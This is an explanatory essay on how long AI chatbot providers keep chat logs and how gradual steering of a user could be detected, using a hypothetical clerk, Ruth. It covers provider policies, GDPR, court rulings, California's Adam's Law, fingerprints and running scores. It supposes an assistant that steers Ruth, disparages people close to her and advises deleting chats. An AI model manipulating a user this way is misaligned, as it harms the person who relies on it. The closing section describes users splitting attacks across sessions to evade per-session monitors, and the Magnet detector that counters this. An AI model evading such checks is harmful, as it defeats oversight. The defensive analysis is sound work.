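With 30 days of scores, the real rise is 3.3 points and the typical error is 9.5, so the trend cannot be detected. With all 180 days, the real rise is 20 points and the error is 3.9, so the trend is clear. These figures are invented, and the formula assumes that each day's variation is independent of the last. But in general, six times as many days make a steady trend about 15 times larger relative to the error.

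Fast cases such as Wei's don't need months of text, however.

The claim that providers keep chats only briefly is true of temporary chats, deleted chats and much business traffic, but mostly false for saved chats, which the largest consumer services already keep for 18 months or until the user deletes them. A longer retention period would therefore mainly add text that somebody had asked the provider not to keep. That text may be unusually valuable as evidence, but the people who wrote it also have the strongest case for having it erased.

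Even if all three claims were true, it wouldn't follow that providers should keep everything for longer. Longer retention would be justified only if someone looked at the record and learned something from it that they couldn't learn by a less intrusive method. Even a complete set of Ruth's chats couldn't show what she would have done without the assistant.

### What thirty days adds

Anthropic used a similar argument when it made 30-day retention compulsory for its strongest models from 9 June 2026. It said its automated systems can detect some misuse, such as state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, only by analysing many prompts and replies together. The rule changed nothing for personal accounts, because the company already stored those chats. By default, no employee can read the stored text, but a small group of approved reviewers can open flagged material, and a log they can't alter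 records each time they do. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the company is legally required to keep it.

Anthropic only softened the requirement, although CX Today reported in a September headline that the company was dropping it. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still gave 30 days as the default minimum, and the company had added two models to the list on the 9th. Eligible customers can use some of the models without retention for a limited time, while Anthropic introduces a replacement. Under the replacement, described in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of it and sends them any warnings. The Stack reports that customers will set their own retention policies for this data.

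OpenAI agrees that some risks appear only across several interactions, but it doesn't want to make its customers accept retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) announced a system that searches stored text for patterns. The text is kept either on the customer's own infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. OpenAI's staff learn the category and severity of an alert but can't read the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that early customers were testing the system.

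Anthropic's rule would have added nothing to Ruth's record if she had a personal account. If she used a workplace tool for which Anthropic had previously stored nothing, Anthropic would have had her conversations from June on 30 June instead of none. That record would cover all of a two-week case but only a sixth of hers, and it would be too short to show the trend in the invented scores.

The monitoring signals Anthropic names for the new system include attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. A clerk who lets an assistant make most of her decisions would not trigger any of these.

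### What European law allows

By contrast, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets an organisation keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. This principle, called storage limitation, doesn't set a number of days. A provider could name detecting gradual steering as a purpose, but it would have to show why that required keeping everyone's chats for a year or two. Hoping that old chats might prove useful wouldn't be enough. The GDPR also gives extra protection to data about health, religion and sex life, all of which people discuss with chatbots.

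The GDPR also includes a right to erasure. If Ruth asks a provider to erase a chat, the provider must normally do so without undue delay once it no longer needs the text or once she withdraws the consent it relied on. Exceptions include text the provider must keep by law and text someone needs for a legal claim. The UK kept very similar rules after leaving the EU, and those rules would probably apply to a housing association clerk in Britain.

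A legislature could create a legal duty to keep chats. The EU did this for phone and internet records in 2006, with a directive that made telecoms companies store data on who contacted whom, when and from where, for six months to two years. In 2014, the EU Court of Justice declared the directive invalid in *Digital Rights Ireland*. The court accepted that fighting serious crime was a legitimate aim and that the data could help, but it objected that the directive covered practically everyone, including people with no connection to any crime. It also found that the directive set no adequate limits on who could see the data and didn't tie the length of storage to how useful each kind of data was.

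The ruling doesn't settle the matter for chatbots, because it concerned a duty the state had imposed to help the police, whereas a provider might choose to keep chats to protect its users. But the case against keeping everyone's chats is stronger in one respect, because chat logs are almost entirely content. The directive excluded the content of calls and messages, and this was one reason the Court found that it left the essence of the right to privacy intact.

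They would also need to last about as long. Preserving all of Ruth's 180 days after a discovery delay like the one in the Wei case would take a write clock of about two years, which was the directive's maximum.

The Court has since accepted narrower measures in other cases, including orders to preserve particular data quickly when the authorities suspect a serious crime.

### Who else could use a long record

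Keeping more text gives a thief more to steal. If a service deleted text two years after it was written instead of 30 days, and people chatted at the same rate, it would hold about 24 times as much text, and someone who copied its storage once would get all of it. Such thefts happen even to large companies, including Microsoft in 2023. Storing the text separately under strong encryption would reduce the risk but not remove it, because someone must hold the keys.

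Courts and governments can also demand records that a company kept for another purpose. In the copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, although OpenAI objected that this overrode their privacy. A record that might show how the assistant influenced Ruth would also be the best evidence against her. She may have wanted help understanding what had happened to her, but the same record could help a prosecutor show that she planned the leak.

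People who know about such an archive may speak less freely. Suppose Ruth had really found wrongdoing at the association. In May she might want to ask whether the law protects people who report it, before telling anyone who could identify her. If she knew the provider would keep the question for two years, she might not ask. The Court of Justice made a related point in 2014, saying that storing people's data without informing them was likely to make them feel constantly watched.

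Keeping logs longer would probably still leave a provider with more text, even if some cautious users moved to services that keep nothing. If a provider kept six months of text instead of one, five in six users would have to leave before it held less than before. But the people who left might well be those with the most sensitive conversations, and those who stayed might say less.

A long chat history could also help whoever is trying to influence the user. Ruth's would show what she resents, when she is lonely, and which arguments had worked on her. The evidence that access to such a history would make an AI more influential is still weak. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, giving the model access to earlier chats made little difference to most outcomes, but that model wasn't set up to find out what influenced each person. A provider can reduce this danger by storing conversations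 as evidence in an archive that the assistant can't read.

### Preserving chats after a warning

In 2026 California enacted a law that requires providers to keep some chats after a warning, but it had first considered one that would have deleted them. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), the bill as it stood on 1 July would have put children's companion chatbots into an "ephemeral mode" by default. The provider would have permanently deleted each conversation within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember earlier ones. Without that consent, almost no record would have remained of a case that developed over months.

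The final version dropped this mode. The governor signed the bill on 10 September as Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that OpenAI publicly supported it. The law's main requirements take effect on 1 July 2027.

The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) requires a provider to preserve certain conversations for at least three years if it has given notice of a credible and imminent threat that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm. The provider has the same duty if it knows, based on the child's conversations, that the child has died or seriously harmed themselves. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the duty covers a provider that learns of a death from the news.

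The duty covers only conversations that indicate serious self-harm or a risk of it. If a child had spent four months coming to rely on a chatbot before first mentioning suicide, the provider wouldn't have to preserve the conversations from those months. The provider isn't allowed to delete the child's account while it holds the preserved conversations, so the earlier ones might survive there, but the law doesn't stop the child from deleting them one by one. Public prosecutors can sue a provider that fails to preserve what it should, but the section that lets families sue doesn't cover this duty.

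The law would not help Ruth, because she is an adult and nothing in her chats concerned self-harm. It also exempts organisations that offer a companion chatbot only to their staff.

Adam's Law separates storage from memory. By default, it bars a chatbot from carrying earlier conversations with a child into later ones. But for users aged 16 and 17, a provider may store past conversations that the user can choose to continue, as long as it doesn't use them to build a lasting profile.

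A broader version of this policy would let more people report a concern. Ruth's sister could write to the provider in May, and it could stop deleting Ruth's chats without showing them to anyone. Only Ruth or a court could later have them opened. This would limit the harm if the sister was mistaken or if the request came from a controlling partner. The GDPR already gives Ruth herself a similar right to ask an organisation to keep data it no longer needs if she needs it for a legal claim.

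But a warning can preserve only the logs the provider hasn't yet deleted. If the provider deletes each message 30 days after it was written, even the sister's letter in May would come too late to save the messages from February.

### Consent and archives that users hold

A provider could offer longer retention periods to people who want them. Anyone who saves their chats with OpenAI or Anthropic has more or less chosen this already. A more useful option would let users delay permanent deletion. Ruth could decide in January that anything she deleted would stay recoverable for six months. This would protect her if, in June, she deleted something out of shame or at the assistant's suggestion.

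This is hard to reconcile with European law, which lets people withdraw consent at any time, as easily as they gave it. Ruth could cancel the arrangement on the day it started to matter. The archive would also include her manager, her sister and the tenants, none of whom had agreed to anything. Those who opted in would probably be more cautious than average, so their records would be weak evidence about everyone else.

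Users could instead keep the record themselves. The provider might send Ruth a copy of her conversations each month, including temporary chats if she wished, and then delete its own copy on the usual schedule. This would avoid creating one large archive that thieves could target, but it would leave the evidence with the person whose judgement is in question. Ruth could lose it, edit it, or delete it on the assistant's advice.

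Fingerprints would make edits detectable. A cryptographic hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, its fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even a comma gives a different one. Nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the text or, in practice, find a second text that matches it. The provider could store a dated fingerprint of each message and delete the words. If Ruth later produced her copy, anyone could recompute the fingerprints and confirm that she hadn't altered it. At 32 bytes each, the fingerprints for 2,520 messages would take up about 80 kilobytes.

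If the provider computed each fingerprint from the new message and the previous fingerprint, the series would be linked, and leaving out a message would show up as a gap. The provider would also need to give the latest fingerprint to an outsider now and then, so that it couldn't rebuild the series undetected.

Someone who had the fingerprints of short messages could identify the messages by testing likely texts, such as "yes" or "do it", until one matched. Adding a random value to each message before computing its fingerprint prevents this, as long as only the user keeps the random values.

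Fingerprints are useful when somebody still has the text of the chat. They could prove that Ruth's April export was genuine, but if she had no copy of the May chat, they would show only that she and the assistant had exchanged some messages that evening.

### Scores that outlast the text

A provider could also record what it needs to know about each conversation in a running score, then delete the text. Providers already keep some safety scores for longer than the text, but mainly for flagged chats.

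The provider would first write questions that apply to any chat, such as how far the user left a decision to the assistant, or whether the assistant criticised someone close to the user. After each conversation, a language model would score it on each question. The provider would store the scores with the date, the account, and the versions of both the chatbot and the scoring model, then delete the text on its normal schedule. A program would compare each month's scores with the user's earlier ones. If they rose beyond a set limit, the provider would stop deleting that user's chats, and a person would decide whether to look further.

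Scoring each of Ruth's 180 conversations on ten questions would produce 1,800 numbers. These could show her reliance rising between February and April, even if the text from February had been deleted. If someone raised the alarm in late April, the provider could still save the full text of most of April's conversations and all of May's.

The main weakness is that nobody can later score something they didn't think to score at the time. On 1 July, an investigator would want to know when the outside address first came up and who mentioned it. If none of the ten questions dealt with outside contacts, the scores wouldn't show this, and the text would be gone. Scoring mistakes would also be permanent. Moore and colleagues could not have discovered their language model's overcounting if they had no longer had the messages.

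Keeping the last 30 days of conversations would help when the provider replaced its scoring model, because it could run the old and new versions on the same text and measure the difference. Otherwise, if Ruth's scores jumped in April, the provider might not know whether she or the scoring model had changed. The provider could also add a new scoring question and apply it to recent chats, though not to January's.

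Running summaries would preserve a little more. A sentence such as "the assistant agreed that her manager was unfair after she described a meeting" contains information that no score was designed to hold. The provider would have to add new entries without rewriting the old ones. But a summary written in January would still leave out details that seemed unimportant then, which might have included the outside address.

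Keeping a small random sample of full conversations would let the provider check its scores across millions of users, but it would help little in Ruth's case. A 5% sample of her conversations would contain about nine, with a 23% chance of including at least one of five important ones.

Scores and summaries linked to an account are personal data, so they need their own justification and time limit. They may be more sensitive than the chats. A thief would have to read six months of Ruth's conversations to learn how dependent she had become, but could see it at a glance in a chart of her scores. The chart would also help anyone who wanted to steer her, which is a good reason to keep it from the assistant and from staff whose job is to increase use.

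### A detector that works across sessions

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, tested a related design on a different problem, catching users who split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests and make each one in a separate session. Someone trying to steal passwords, for instance, might ask for a login page one day and an email template the next.

Experts first list the parts that each kind of attack requires. A language model then reads the assistant's replies in each session and marks which of these parts they contain. Magnet combines the results from all of a user's sessions into a single inventory of every part that has appeared in any of them. It flags the user when the inventory contains a large enough share of the parts for any one attack.

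Isak and Dressman compared it with two other detectors on 336 test cases, using the same language model for all three. One judged each session separately. The other picked the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history and judged those together. The F1 score in the table combines the share of attacks a detector found with the share of its flags that were correct.

| Detector | Attacks found | Flags that were correct | F1 score |
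|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Magnet | 75.0% | About 95%, from the other two figures | 84.0% |

Looking across sessions made a big difference, since the detector that judged them separately missed more than half of the attacks. Magnet's lead over the other method is much smaller, at three percentage points, or about five attacks if about half of the test cases were attacks.

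Magnet's results would also look worse outside the test. If half the test cases were attacks, as assumed above, it wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. At those rates, among a million users, including 1,000 attackers, it would catch 750 attackers and wrongly flag nearly 36,000 other users, so only about 2% of its flags would be right. A provider might accept that if a flag only paused deletion, but it would then keep the chats of tens of thousands of people who had done nothing wrong.

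Magnet's inventory could be kept after the conversations are deleted, because adding a new session requires only the earlier marks. Isak and Dressman acknowledge that Magnet can find only attacks whose parts experts have listed in advance. They suggest adapting it to delusions or crises that build up over weeks or months, by tracking the user's state instead of the parts the user has collected, but they haven't tested this.

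Magnet would need substantial changes to work for Ruth's case. It doesn't use the user's messages, so it couldn't show whether she or the assistant led. A mark never disappears, so the inventory would look the same whether she had relied heavily on the assistant for only one week in March or continuously since then. The experts' list would also be harder to write. A password-stealing kit needs a login page, but people can come to trust an assistant in many ways, and most of the steps also occur in harmless conversations.
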